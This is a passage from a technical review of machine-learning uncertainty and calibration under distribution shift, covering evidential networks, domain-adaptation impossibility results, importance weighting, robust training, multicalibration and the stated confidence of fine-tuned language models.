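Spreading the distribution includes probabilities that fit the data less well than 80%, and because cross-entropy is convex, this raises the average loss. The loss is therefore lowest when the distribution is a single point, which represents no epistemic uncertainty. This is true even when the network has seen only ten scans, so minimizing the loss trains it to express more certainty than its data can support.

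Other methods average the probabilities and then compute one loss, as in the formula from Davies and colleagues. Without the regulariser, this loss depends only on the mean. Evidence of (1, 1, 1) and evidence of (50, 50, 50) both give a loss of $\ln 3$, so the data do not determine which of them the network outputs.

The regulariser therefore decides the spread. Suppose it is the divergence of the whole predicted Dirichlet from a flat one, with weight $\lambda$, added to the average loss of the draws. For a kind of input whose true class probabilities are $\eta_k$, the optimum is

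$$\alpha_k = 1 + \frac{\eta_k}{\lambda}, \qquad S = K + \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

With two classes, the strength is 102 when $\lambda = 0.01$ and 12 when $\lambda = 0.1$, whether the network learned from a hundred scans or a million. Shen and colleagues develop this criticism for a wide class of evidential losses in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) and conclude that the reported epistemic uncertainty does not vanish even with unlimited data.

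The regulariser that Davies and colleagues describe has a different flaw. If a kind of scan shows a tumour exactly half the time, the regulariser penalises any evidence for "tumour" on the healthy scans and any evidence for "healthy" on the tumour scans. Equal evidence for both does not improve the mean, so the optimum is no evidence at all and an uncertainty of 100%, even after a million such scans, although that uncertainty is entirely aleatoric.

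Davies and colleagues found that in some text-classification tasks, the Dirichlet strength alone predicted the correct class as accurately as the network did. A pure measure of unfamiliarity would not indicate whether a review is positive or negative. Davies and colleagues attribute the effect to the regulariser, which removes more evidence for classes that the network confuses more often. The effect was weak or absent in prior networks and EDL-GEN, which train on unrelated inputs.

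Jürgens and colleagues compared the spread with how much an ordinary network's predictions vary when the training data are redrawn. They measured this variation by drawing 100 new training sets of the same size and training a network on each. An ensemble estimates something similar, though its members usually share one training set. The task had two classes and a single input between 0 and 0.5, with training sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 examples.

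Networks trained without a regulariser on the loss averaged over the draws predicted almost no uncertainty, and their evidence was still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. A regulariser with $\lambda = 0.01$ widened the distributions, but they still differed substantially from the reference, especially for inputs above 0.5, where there were no training data. None of the six values of $\lambda$ tested between 0 and 0.5 brought the distributions close to the reference. When the loss used only the mean, repeated runs on the same data gave very different spreads.

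Jürgens and colleagues do not claim that their reference is the only correct measure of epistemic uncertainty, since it depends on the network and the loss. Their theorem about regularised losses is fairly weak, because it proves only that some value of $\lambda$ gives the wrong spread for some input. The simulations and the formula for $S$ are stronger evidence that tuning $\lambda$ will not solve the problem.

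### Ranking without a meaningful scale

Evidential networks have done well at detecting unrelated inputs and at choosing which examples to label next. Jürgens and colleagues point out that these tasks only require ranking inputs by uncertainty. For example, a hospital that sends the 5% most unfamiliar scans to a radiologist needs an unfamiliar knee X-ray to score higher than a familiar chest X-ray, but it doesn't need to know what an uncertainty of 40% means.

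The losses that train only on ordinary examples do not guarantee even this ranking, because they do not constrain the network's output on other inputs. A network that computes evidence as the exponential of its last layer's output can produce enormous evidence for inputs far from the training data. Jürgens and colleagues suggest that the scores work because they resemble a density estimate in feature space, but they say this explanation needs more research.

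Evidential scores may share the weakness of density methods on shifted data. Postels and colleagues tested PostNet, which combines the two approaches by estimating the density of each class's features and using it to set the Dirichlet parameters. The probability that PostNet ranked a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one was 0.784 on CIFAR-10-C and 0.743 on CIFAR-100-C, compared with 0.782 and 0.762 for the softmax of an ordinary network.

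Evidential training can still improve the mean probabilities, as it did in Xie and colleagues' language-model tests, but that is not evidence about whether the spread measures epistemic uncertainty.

### Epistemic calibration

Hoarau proposes a test of such claims in *Can We Trust Our Models?* (2026). The test applies to any two-class method that outputs a distribution over probabilities, including ensembles, whose members act as samples from that distribution. A model is epistemically calibrated if, among all inputs with the same predicted distribution, the fraction in the positive class equals the distribution's mean.

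Epistemic calibration is stricter than ordinary calibration. Suppose an ensemble's average prediction is a 70% chance of a tumour for every scan in a set, and 70% of the scans show one. Its members agree closely on half of the scans, where 80% show a tumour, and disagree on the rest, where 60% do. The average is calibrated overall but not within either half. In an epistemically calibrated model, the spread contains no information about the answer beyond the mean.

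The measure Hoarau proposes, the expected epistemic calibration error (EECE), groups similar predicted distributions into bins. Within each bin it compares the members' mean squared distance from the observed frequency with the variance they report. The comparison sounds like a direct test of the spread, but an identity from Hoarau's own proof shows otherwise. Let $r$ be the observed frequency, $\bar h$ the average prediction and $h_m$ the prediction of member $m$. Then

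$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(r - h_m)^2 = (r - \bar h)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_m(h_m)$$

Subtracting the reported variance leaves $(r - \bar h)^2$, the squared calibration error of the average prediction. If 70% of a group of scans show tumours, this error is zero whether three members predict 69%, 70% and 71% or 40%, 70% and 100%. An evidential network whose spread depends only on $\lambda$ could therefore pass the test if its mean predictions were calibrated.

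Hoarau turned CIFAR-10 into ten two-class tasks, such as "truck or not", and trained small models on compressed versions of the images. Deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and a Laplace approximation all had an EECE of about 0.01 or less. DropConnect, which switches off random connections instead of whole units, had an EECE close to zero. Random forests, which average many decision trees, did worst among the methods suited to the test, with an EECE of 0.04.

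The binning may account for part of the random forest's error. Suppose one tree predicts 40% for one scan and 80% for another, a second tree predicts the reverse, and the tumour rate is 60%. If both scans fall into one bin, each tree's average prediction in that bin matches the tumour rate, but the reported variance is 0.04, so the EECE is also 0.04. Grouping scans with different predictions is hard to avoid with 100 trees and 100 bins, and Hoarau acknowledges that the number of bins needed can grow exponentially with the number of ensemble members.

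A method based on class centres, similar to DUQ without its neural network, scored between 0.05 and 0.08. This is little evidence against DUQ, because the method does not output a distribution over probabilities, so Hoarau had to construct one from its uncertainty score. The experiments did not include evidential networks or data from a changed source.

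## Training for specified shifts, and what training data cannot settle

A network can detect that a scan is unfamiliar without being able to identify what it shows. In some cases no method could identify it, because all the data a developer can collect without new labels are consistent with opposite answers. Methods for specified shifts therefore assume something about how the data will change, and their probabilities are only as reliable as that assumption.

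### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose a hospital trains a model on scans taken without contrast dye. A second hospital uses a dye that gives half of all lesions a bright rim and half a dark rim, and nothing else in its scans helps with the diagnosis. In world A, 80% of the bright-rimmed lesions and 20% of the dark-rimmed ones are tumours. In world B, the percentages are reversed.

The developer has all the labelled scans from the training hospital and as many unlabelled scans from the new one as she likes. These data are identical in the two worlds, so any training method produces the same model in both. Take all the new scans to which that model gives a tumour probability of $v$, and let $s$ be the share of them with a bright rim. The share that are tumours is

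$$0.2 + 0.6s \ \text{ in world A}, \qquad 0.8 - 0.6s \ \text{ in world B}$$

A model is calibrated in both worlds only if both expressions equal $v$, which requires $s = 1/2$ and $v = 50\%$. Such a model gives every new scan the base rate, so its predictions do not help a doctor.

| Tumour probability for bright and dark rims | Calibration gap, world A | Calibration gap, world B | Brier score, world A | Brier score, world B |
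|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 0 | 60 points | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| 65% and 35% | 15 points | 45 points | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Twenty labelled scans of bright-rimmed lesions would almost certainly change this, since about 16 would be tumours in world A and about 4 in world B. More scans from the training hospital, a larger ensemble or a distance-aware last layer would not.

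### What the impossibility theorems assume

Covariate shift holds in both worlds. The training hospital has no dye scans, so in either world a single rule $P(y \mid x)$ can describe both hospitals. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, turned this observation into a general result about accuracy. Their learner sees labelled examples from the original source and unlabelled examples from the new one, and there are two classes. They consider three assumptions:

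- $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same (covariate shift).
- The rules the learner can choose from can barely tell the two sets of inputs apart.
- One of those rules has a low error on both sources.

Earlier work had shown that learning is possible when the training source and the new source have similar inputs and one rule predicts well on both. Ben-David and colleagues prove that covariate shift combined with only one of these conditions is not enough. For any learner and any sample sizes, some labelling satisfies covariate shift and that one condition but, with probability at least one half, gives the learner an error of at least 50% on the new source.

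In the construction for similar inputs, the training examples are all healthy and lie at odd multiples of a tiny step along a line, while the new examples lie at the even multiples. No point occurs in both sets, so the covariate shift assumption holds whether the new points are all healthy or all tumours. Any classifier's error rates under those two labellings add up to 100%.

No real disease alternates like this from one point to the next. The theorem describes the worst case, and it requires the set of possible inputs to be very large compared with the complexity of the rules. It rules out a guarantee based on covariate shift alone, but a method may still succeed on real data. Ben-David and Urner found in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under much stronger assumptions, the number of examples needed grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, although most of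 them can be unlabelled examples from the new source.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) examines when a developer can work out a classifier's accuracy on new data without labels. Even with perfect knowledge of the training distribution and the new inputs, an arbitrary classifier's accuracy is identifiable only when that knowledge, together with the assumptions about the shift, determines a unique $P(y \mid x)$ for the new data. The result also applies to calibration. A calibrated model's average confidence equals its accuracy, so anyone who could guarantee a given classifier's calibration at the new hospital could work out its accuracy there without labels.

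A simpler example than their bell curves shows the effect. At the training hospital, half of the scans show a tumour, and a shadow appears on 90% of the tumour scans and 30% of the healthy ones. At the new hospital, 42% of the unlabelled scans have a shadow. Either covariate shift or label shift could explain that figure.

| At the new hospital | If covariate shift | If label shift |
|---|---|---|
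| Share of scans that show a tumour | 39% | 20% |
| Chance of a tumour, given a shadow | 75% | 43% |
| Chance of a tumour, given no shadow | 12.5% | 3.4% |
| Accuracy of answering "tumour" whenever there is a shadow | 82% | 74% |

Either assumption gives a definite answer, but the scans don't show which one is right, though a doctor may know. If the new hospital is a screening clinic for the same population, label shift is the natural guess.

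Garg and colleagues also show that accuracy on shifted data can be estimated well in practice, despite the theorem. Their method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of validation examples above it equals the model's accuracy on those examples. The share of new examples above the same threshold is then the predicted accuracy on the new data. On artificial and natural shifts, including some from WILDS, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. They point out that the method must still fail on some shifts.

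### Weighting the training examples

Importance weighting assumes covariate shift and overlapping inputs. It counts each training example in proportion to how much more common such inputs are in the new data:

$$w(x) = \frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{T}\left[\ell(x,y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{S}\left[w(x)\,\ell(x,y)\right]$$

Here $S$ is the source of the training data, $T$ is the new source and $\ell$ is any loss. The formula holds because $P(y \mid x)$ is the same in both sources and cancels. It also requires $p_S(x)$ to be positive wherever $p_T(x)$ is. For the dye scans, $p_S(x)$ is zero, so the weight is undefined.

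Thin overlap is nearly as bad. Suppose 1,000 training scans include one scan of a child, and half of the new hospital's patients are children. The child's scan gets a weight of $0.5/0.001 = 500$ and each adult's scan a weight of about 0.5, so the child's scan carries half of the total weight. If the model is wrong on 5% of the adults, the estimated error rate at the new hospital is 2.5% if it classified the child's scan correctly and 52.5% if it did not. A standard formula for the effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, gives about 4. If a developer fitted a temperature with these weights, the result would depend largely on the child's scan.

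For images, $p_S$ and $p_T$ are unknown, so developers usually train a second classifier to distinguish the two sources and convert its output into weights. With equal numbers of scans from both sources, a training scan that the classifier gives a 20% probability of coming from the new hospital gets a weight of $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$. This method fails when the classifier can separate the sources almost perfectly. Zech and colleagues' network identified the source hospital of almost every chest X-ray, so nearly all of the training scans would have had weights close to zero.

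One response is to train the network to produce features that look alike for both hospitals, so that the inputs overlap in feature space. In the dye example, this would mean discarding the colour of the rim, the only information that could help with the diagnosis. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) criticises the theory behind such methods for ignoring this loss of information, and argues that requiring identical distributions is often far too strict. Its own bound depends on how far the source inputs cover the new ones.

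Weighting can also do harm when covariate shift does not hold. Ben-David and colleagues give an example with a single measurement between 0 and 1. In the training data, every case is a tumour except those between 0.7 and 0.9, and all the new cases lie above 0.9. The model has to call everything below some cut-off a tumour and everything above it healthy. Ordinary training puts the cut-off at 0.7, so the model calls every new case healthy. Weighted training uses only the training cases above 0.9 and moves the cut-off to 1, so the model calls every new case a tumour. Weighting therefore cuts the error rate from 100% to zero if $P(y \mid x)$ is unchanged, but raises it from zero to 100% if the answers above 0.9 have flipped. The developer sees the same data in both cases.

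Recent tests tend to use data that satisfy the assumption by design. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) proposes a training loss for calibration under covariate shift and reports lower calibration error on simulated data in all three calibration settings it considers. The simulations use the same labelling rule in both sources, so covariate shift is guaranteed. In one of them, the new points fill a square, 36% of which lies outside the training square. Success there depends on the rule continuing smoothly beyond the training data, which is reasonable for a simulated boundary but does not hold in the dye example.

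### Training for the worst case

Distributionally robust training does not require the developer to know the new distribution, only a set $\mathcal{U}$ that contains it. The model minimises its loss on the worst member of the set:

$$\min_\theta \ \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\left[\ell(\theta; x, y)\right]$$

In the common version, GroupDRO, the members are known groups in the training data, such as hospitals or demographic groups. Training then minimises the average loss on whichever group the model currently does worst on.

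The effect on confidence is easiest to see when the model's inputs don't distinguish the groups. Suppose a certain kind of scan shows a tumour 90% of the time at one hospital and 60% of the time at another, and the two supply equally many scans. Ordinary training leads to a predicted probability of 75%, which gives an NLL of 0.40 at the 90% hospital and 0.73 at the 60% hospital. Training for the worst case lowers the prediction to 60%, which changes the losses to 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. It goes no lower because 60% gives the smallest possible loss at the 60% hospital. The model is then calibrated at that hospital but 30 points underconfident at the other.

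With log-loss and two classes, the worst-case answer is in general the probability closest to 50% among those the set allows. If the set includes both dye worlds, that answer is 50% for every dye scan. Enlarging the set to be safe makes the model less informative, while a smaller set may leave out the shift that occurs. If the model can recognise the hospital from the scan, it can state 90% at one and 60% at the other. This removes the conflict for those two hospitals but does not determine what the model should state at a third.

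The objective may have little effect on the confidence of large networks, because once a network classifies every training example correctly, larger logits lower the loss of every group, including the worst. Importance weights have the same problem.

### Calibration in every training environment

If patients with a predicted risk of 90% turn out to be ill 85% of the time at one hospital and 95% of the time at another, the model may be calibrated on the pooled data, but it is probably using something that means different things at the two hospitals. Wald, Feder and colleagues built on this idea in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (2021). They ask for calibration in each training environment $e$ separately:

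$$\mathbb{E}\left[Y \mid f(X) = v,\ E = e\right] = v \quad \text{for every } e \text{ and } v$$

This assumes that the training environments vary in the way future ones will. Without further conditions, it guarantees calibration only on mixtures of the training environments. Their theorem gives conditions under which it guarantees more.

Write the two classes as $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. Given the class, the stable features follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $y\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ everywhere. The $d$ unstable features follow a Gaussian with mean $y\mu_i$ and covariance $\Sigma_i$, which differ between environments. The classifier is linear, with weights $w_s$ on the stable features and $w_u$ on the unstable ones. Wald and colleagues show that if it is calibrated in all $k$ environments and not constant, the ratio

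$$\frac{w_s^\top\mu + w_u^\top\mu_i}{w_s^\top\Sigma w_s + w_u^\top\Sigma_i w_u}$$

must be the same in every environment. Each environment adds an equation that $w_u$ has to satisfy. If $k > 2d$ and the environments are in general position, which excludes only coincidences of probability zero, the sole solution is $w_u = 0$. The classifier then ignores the unstable features and is calibrated in every other environment of this kind.

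An example with one unstable feature, the brightness $x$ of a marker, shows why two environments may not be enough.

| Training hospital | Mean brightness, tumour and healthy | Variance | Log-odds the marker adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1 and −1 | 1 | $2x$ |
| South | 3 and −3 | 3 | $2x$ |
| East | −1 and 1 | 1 | $-2x$ |

The marker behaves differently at the North and South hospitals, but a given brightness implies the same probability of the outcome at both, so a model that relies on the marker is calibrated at each. Only data from the East show that the marker is unstable.

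The theorem assumes unlimited data and the same share of tumours in every environment, but in Zech and colleagues' study, pneumonia was far more common at one hospital than at another. With four training hospitals, the theorem covers only one unstable feature. A second theorem, for linear regression, also allows the distribution of stable causes to change and needs a similar number of environments. Wald and colleagues describe their theory more as motivation for the approach than as a full justification.

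They propose three ways to apply it. The simplest is to choose, among models whose accuracy on held-out training-source data exceeds a threshold, the one with the lowest average ECE across environments. The next adjusts a trained model's probabilities with isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing function $z$ from stated to observed probabilities. The ordinary version pools the environments, and the robust version minimises the Brier score of the worst one:

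$$z^* = \arg\min_z\ \max_{e}\ \frac{1}{N_e}\sum_{i=1}^{N_e}\bigl(z(f_{e,i}) - y_i\bigr)^2$$

The most powerful method, CLOvE (calibration loss over environments), fine-tunes the top of the network on its usual loss plus the MMCE penalty computed separately in each environment. Deep CORAL trains the network to produce features with similar means and covariances in every environment. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) tries to learn features for which the same last layer is best in every environment. The table shows percentage accuracy at an unseen hospital for Camelyon17 and in the worst region for FMoW.

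| Dataset and training | Original model | Pooled isotonic | Robust isotonic | CLOvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW, ordinary | 32.6 | 33.1 | 37.2 | 44.2 |
| FMoW, Deep CORAL | 31.7 | 31.8 | 33.9 | 40.1 |
| FMoW, IRM | 31.3 | 31.8 | 34.4 | 42.2 |
| Camelyon17, ordinary | 66.7 | 71.2 | 71.2 | 75.8 |
| Camelyon17, Deep CORAL | 72.4 | 76.0 | 76.8 | 80.0 |
| Camelyon17, IRM | 70.9 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 74.0 |

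CLOvE was best in every row. On CivilComments, accuracy averaged over the demographic groups was 63.7% with ordinary training and 71.7% with GroupDRO. Robust isotonic regression raised these to 79.0% and 78.5%, so GroupDRO no longer had an advantage. Isotonic regression can change accuracy because, unlike temperature scaling, it can move the decision threshold between the two classes.

These results are about accuracy, and a more accurate model can still be overconfident at the unseen hospital. Some of the gain may also have come from extra data, since CLOvE trained a small additional network on labelled validation data, while the original models learned only from the training set. The researchers also changed the Camelyon17 split to put four hospitals in training instead of three, which makes the figures hard to compare with those of other studies. With ordinary training on Camelyon17, accuracy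 had a standard deviation of 14.4 points between runs, which is larger than any of the improvements.

### Choosing a model by its calibration

Choosing a model by its average ECE worked well in a controlled test by Wald and colleagues. Each image showed a coloured digit whose shape agreed with the label 75% of the time in every environment. The colour agreed 90% and 80% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% in the test environment. The model with the best validation accuracy scored 85% in training and 11% in the test. Choosing by ECE, with a minimum accuracy set just below 75%, gave 65% in the test. Setting the minimum above 75% made test accuracy drop sharply. The right minimum was the accuracy of a model that uses only shape, which a developer would not normally know.

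Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, tried a related rule on a much larger scale. They trained 540 models on three image collections with five methods, including GroupDRO, IRM and CORAL, and saved 51 checkpoints of each. Their rule keeps the checkpoints within half a point of the best accuracy on the training sources, then picks one by its NLL and class-wise calibration error on those same sources.

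On the 360 runs not used to develop it, the rule lowered average NLL on the unseen source by 0.03 compared with choosing by accuracy alone. Average accuracy rose by 0.2 points, which is within the margin of error. Across all 540 runs, the rule lowered accuracy on the unseen source in 118, and in 76 of those by at least one point.

The accuracy requirement was essential. When Liu and colleagues selected by ECE alone on Office-Home, in 94% of runs they got the version saved before training began, and the average accuracy was 2.6%. An untrained network can be well calibrated because it spreads its probability over the 65 classes and is right about as often as chance.

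Even the selected models gave poor probabilities on the unseen source. Their average NLL on Office-Home was 4.24, although they were right 61% of the time. Giving all 65 classes equal probability would yield a lower NLL of $\ln 65$, or 4.17. A few runs with extremely confident mistakes could dominate this average, but choosing among the saved versions did not remove them.

### Calibrating on several other sources

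Gong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift*, kept the classifier fixed and used extra sources only to set its confidence. They start from a bound on how much a loss $\ell$ can differ between the calibration data $C$ and the new data $T$:

$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}_C[\ell] - \mathbb{E}_T[\ell]\bigr| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_C(w)\;\mathbb{E}_C[\ell^2]}, \qquad w(x) = \frac{p_T(x)}{p_C(x)}$$

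Calibration data from several sources are more likely to overlap with the new data, which keeps the variance of $w$ low, so the developer need not compute $w$. On Office-Home, the researchers trained a model on one style of image, fitted temperatures on two others and tested on the fourth. One version fits a single temperature to the pooled calibration images. The other groups these images into eight clusters by their features, fits a temperature to each cluster, and gives a new image the temperature of the nearest cluster. The table shows ECE in per cent for each unseen style.

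| Temperature fitted on | Clip art | Art | Product images | Photographs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no recalibration) | 14.7 | 9.3 | 5.7 | 4.9 | 8.7 |
| The training style | 18.0 | 10.8 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 10.5 |
| Two other styles, pooled | 10.0 | 4.2 | 5.6 | 7.5 | 6.8 |
| Two other styles, by cluster | 11.4 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| Labelled images of the unseen style | 4.1 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.9 |

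Fitting the temperature on pooled data from two other styles, rather than on the training style, removed more than half of the avoidable error on average. But on photographs, it left calibration worse than with no recalibration. For a model trained on product images, ECE on photographs rose from 4.6% to 10.8%. On DomainNet, a larger collection with six styles, the pooled temperature also cut average ECE, from 17.0% to 7.8%, but raised it from 11.8% to 13.4% on photographs.

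Gong and colleagues explain this by overlap. Photographs are at the realistic end of the range of styles, so the other styles overlap with them less than with art. The less realistic styles probably also needed a larger reduction in confidence than photographs did.

They also compared their methods with TransCal and weighted temperature scaling, which both fit the temperature using importance weights. TransCal had an average ECE of 15.4% and weighted temperature scaling had 9.8%, even though both use unlabelled images of the unseen style. The comparison is loose because the figures come from earlier papers with differently trained classifiers. Relative to their own baselines, TransCal removed about a quarter of the avoidable error and weighted temperature scaling removed none.

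### Multicalibration

A developer can also divide a single dataset into groups instead of collecting data from several sources. Suppose a model gives each scan in a large set a 20% chance of showing a tumour, and half the scans are from patients under 60 and half from older patients. If 10% of the younger patients and 30% of the older ones have tumours, the model is calibrated on the whole set. At a clinic that sees only older patients, its estimates would be 10 percentage points too low.

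Multicalibration rules this out by requiring calibration in many overlapping groups at once. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, write the condition as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(Y - f(X))\,h(X) \mid f(X)\right] = 0 \quad \text{for every } h \in \mathcal{H}$$

A function $h$ that is 1 for patients over 60 and 0 for everyone else demands calibration among the older patients, so the model has to give the two age groups different probabilities. The functions may also take other values, and then they act as weights. For any new source that differs by covariate shift,

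$$\mathbb{E}_T\left[Y - f(X) \mid f(X) = v\right] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_S\left[w(X)\,(Y - f(X)) \mid f(X) = v\right]}{\mathbb{E}_S\left[w(X) \mid f(X) = v\right]}$$

If $\mathcal{H}$ contains the importance weight $w$, the numerator is zero and the model is also calibrated on the new source. The developer doesn't need to know in advance which shift will occur, as long as the shift's weight function is in $\mathcal{H}$. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) relaxes this requirement to weights that functions in the class can approximate, and cites findings that multicalibrated predictors match explicit reweighting and often outperform it.

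The overlap condition still applies. No function of the training data can represent scans with dye, and checking calibration among children requires data from more than one child.

Wu and colleagues go beyond covariate shift by letting $h$ depend on the answer as well as the input. They prove that if $\mathcal{H}$ contains the ratio $p_e(x,y)/p_S(x,y)$ for every environment $e$, where $S$ is now the pooled data, multicalibration is equivalent to the invariance that IRM aims for. The same predictor then serves every environment, and adjusting its outputs would not improve it in any of them.

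The more shifts of this kind $\mathcal{H}$ includes, the fewer predictors satisfy the condition. With $h(x,y) = y$, the prediction would have to equal the answer every time, which is impossible when the input does not determine the answer. Requiring calibration in both dye worlds similarly left only the model that predicts 50% for every scan.

### How well training environments cover new ones

*REVELIO* (2025) found better calibration when new environments resembled the training ones. It estimates how demanding a task is for the person doing it, using data from driving, gaming and a memory test. A model trained on all three had an ECE between 0.06 and 0.11 on people it had not seen. When a model was trained on driving and tested on gaming, or the reverse, it ranked cases poorly and its ECE rose. Its training data included different people but only one activity.

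Under distribution shift, a model's stated probabilities can be too low as well as too high. *RoboJev* (2026) presents a model that judges from images whether a robot has completed its task. The model's ECE was 0.032 on a familiar robot set-up and 0.148 on unseen ones, where it often underestimated the probability of success. The size of the gap is uncertain because some of the bins held few examples, but a training method that simply lowered the stated probability of success would have made this error worse.

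For language models, *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) reports that a correction fitted on one dataset worked nearly as well on a target dataset as one fitted there, if the model was overconfident to a similar degree on both. Sometimes the transferred correction was better, because a dataset on which the model has only a weak bias provides little to learn from. When the biases differed more, fitting on the target dataset tended to work better. To check whether the biases are similar, a developer needs labels from the target dataset, and she could use those labels to fit the correction directly.

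*Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) tries to widen the coverage by training one calibrator on many tasks and several language models. The paper maps training and unseen cases together and uses their overlap to judge whether unseen tasks fall within the calibrator's range. The overlap improved substantially when the number of language models rose from two to three and the number of datasets from five to ten. Such a map can show cases that the training data do not cover, like the dye scans, but not a change in what the same features mean, as at a hospital that puts its marker on healthy and sick patients alike.

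## Pre-training, fine-tuning and the stated confidence of language models

Pre-training means training a network on a large, general collection of images or text before fine-tuning it on the task. This can reduce how much of the later data is new to the network, even when the developer cannot predict how the data will change. A network pre-trained on millions of varied photographs is less likely to fail at a new camera site than one trained only on labelled images from a few sites.

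A smaller drop in accuracy also limits how overconfident a model can be. Average confidence cannot exceed 100%, so a model that is right 63% of the time can be overconfident by at most 37 percentage points, and one that is right 87% of the time by at most 13.

### Model size and pre-training data

In *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration*, Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 100 pre-trained image networks on five datasets and tested each on a source held out from training. On Office-Home, an ordinary 50-layer network correctly classified 62.7% of images in the unseen style, and the best training algorithm designed for distribution shift raised this to 64.7%. A large Vision Transformer with broader pre-training reached 87.4% with ordinary fine-tuning.

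The Vision Transformer was both larger and pre-trained on more data, so this comparison does not separate the effects of size and data. Naganuma and colleagues therefore also compared networks from the same family with different numbers of weights, and identical networks pre-trained on different collections, from 1.4 million to 14 million images. On PACS, which shows seven kinds of object as photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, ECE on the unseen style fell almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of weights. ECE also tended to fall when the same network was pre-trained on more data. The larger collections cover at least 12,000 categories instead of 1,000, so the benefit of more data may come from variety as much as from the number of images.

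Minderer and colleagues had already found in 2021 that larger models were better calibrated under shift. They also found that more pre-training data had no consistent effect on calibration, but they measured this in-distribution, so it does not conflict with the results on PACS.

Those results do not show that a larger network is better at lowering its confidence on a difficult image. A network that was always 100% confident would show the same trend, because its ECE would fall whenever its accuracy rose.

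Increasing model size did not help in the VGG and MLP-Mixer families. EfficientNets, which were designed through an automated search for high validation accuracy, did worse on unseen sources than their ImageNet accuracy would suggest, and were poorly calibrated there after fine-tuning. Some training recipes raised a ResNet's ImageNet accuracy but lowered its accuracy on unseen sources after fine-tuning. High ImageNet accuracy is therefore an unreliable basis for choosing a model for shifted data.

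Naganuma and colleagues left networks pre-trained on billions of web images out of their main comparison, because those images might include some like the test set, which would make the shift look easier than it is. A developer would benefit from this overlap, but she has to ask whether her own data are likely to have it. Web photographs of cats will help more with images from a new camera site than with images made using an unfamiliar contrast dye. Hekler and colleagues similarly found that newer networks lost their calibration advantage once fine-tuned on skin lesions.

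### How fine-tuning brings overconfidence back

A large pre-trained network can quickly learn to classify a few thousand training examples without error, and its logits then keep growing, as they do in ordinary training. Xie and colleagues saw this effect when they fine-tuned Llama3-8B on science questions, which more than doubled its expected calibration error and barely improved its accuracy.

Stronger weight decay during fine-tuning can keep the logits smaller. Naganuma and colleagues found that it improved calibration but could reduce accuracy on datasets whose sources look very different from one another.

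Developers often fine-tune language models with low-rank adapters, which leave the original weights $W_0$ unchanged and learn a small correction:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, for a total of 65,536 weights. Training fewer weights does not prevent overconfidence, though. Calibration still deteriorated when Xie and colleagues used such adapters.

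A Bayesian adapter replaces the single values in $A$ and $B$ with a distribution, for example by fitting a Gaussian around them with the Laplace approximation. The developer then averages the predictions of several sampled adapters. This takes far less memory than an ensemble of complete models because all the samples share $W_0$, but the samples can therefore differ only in what fine-tuning changed. If the original weights produce a confident mistake that fine-tuning did not correct, every sample repeats it. Members of ensembles of fine-tuned language models have similarly made the same mistakes as each other.

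Evidential training also works with adapters. Xie and colleagues used adapters to test IB-EDL, which limits excessive evidence by penalising how much information the model passes on from the input. Calibration error on shifted questions was still large, and the method needs a fixed list of possible answers, which a model writing free text does not have.

### Token probabilities and stated confidence

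A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter "B" can serve as confidence in that option. For a free-form answer, the product of the token probabilities is the probability that the model writes those exact words. Suppose it would write "Paris" 50% of the time and "The capital is Paris" 45% of the time. The model then gives Paris as the answer 95% of the time, but neither string has a probability above 50%.

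Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, which makes their answer probabilities harder to use as a measure of confidence. If the steps arrive at 71, the model is almost certain to write "71" as its answer, even if the steps contain an error. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested these probabilities on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia paragraph. When they used the average probability of the answer's tokens as confidence, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 36%. The same probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.72, so they contained useful information despite being poorly calibrated.

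A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence in words or as a number. This works even if the company that runs the model hides its token probabilities, and the model can take its written reasoning into account. But the model generates a stated "90%" the same way it generates any other text. The probability that it writes "90%" need not be 90%, and neither number need match how often the model is right.

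### What rewards do to confidence

After pre-training, developers commonly adjust language models with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with a high reward more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a model that predicts which answers people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program gives a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the known correct answer and 0 if it does not.

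A reward for correctness favours extreme token probabilities. Suppose that, as far as the model can distinguish, answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%. If the model writes A with probability $\pi$, its expected reward is

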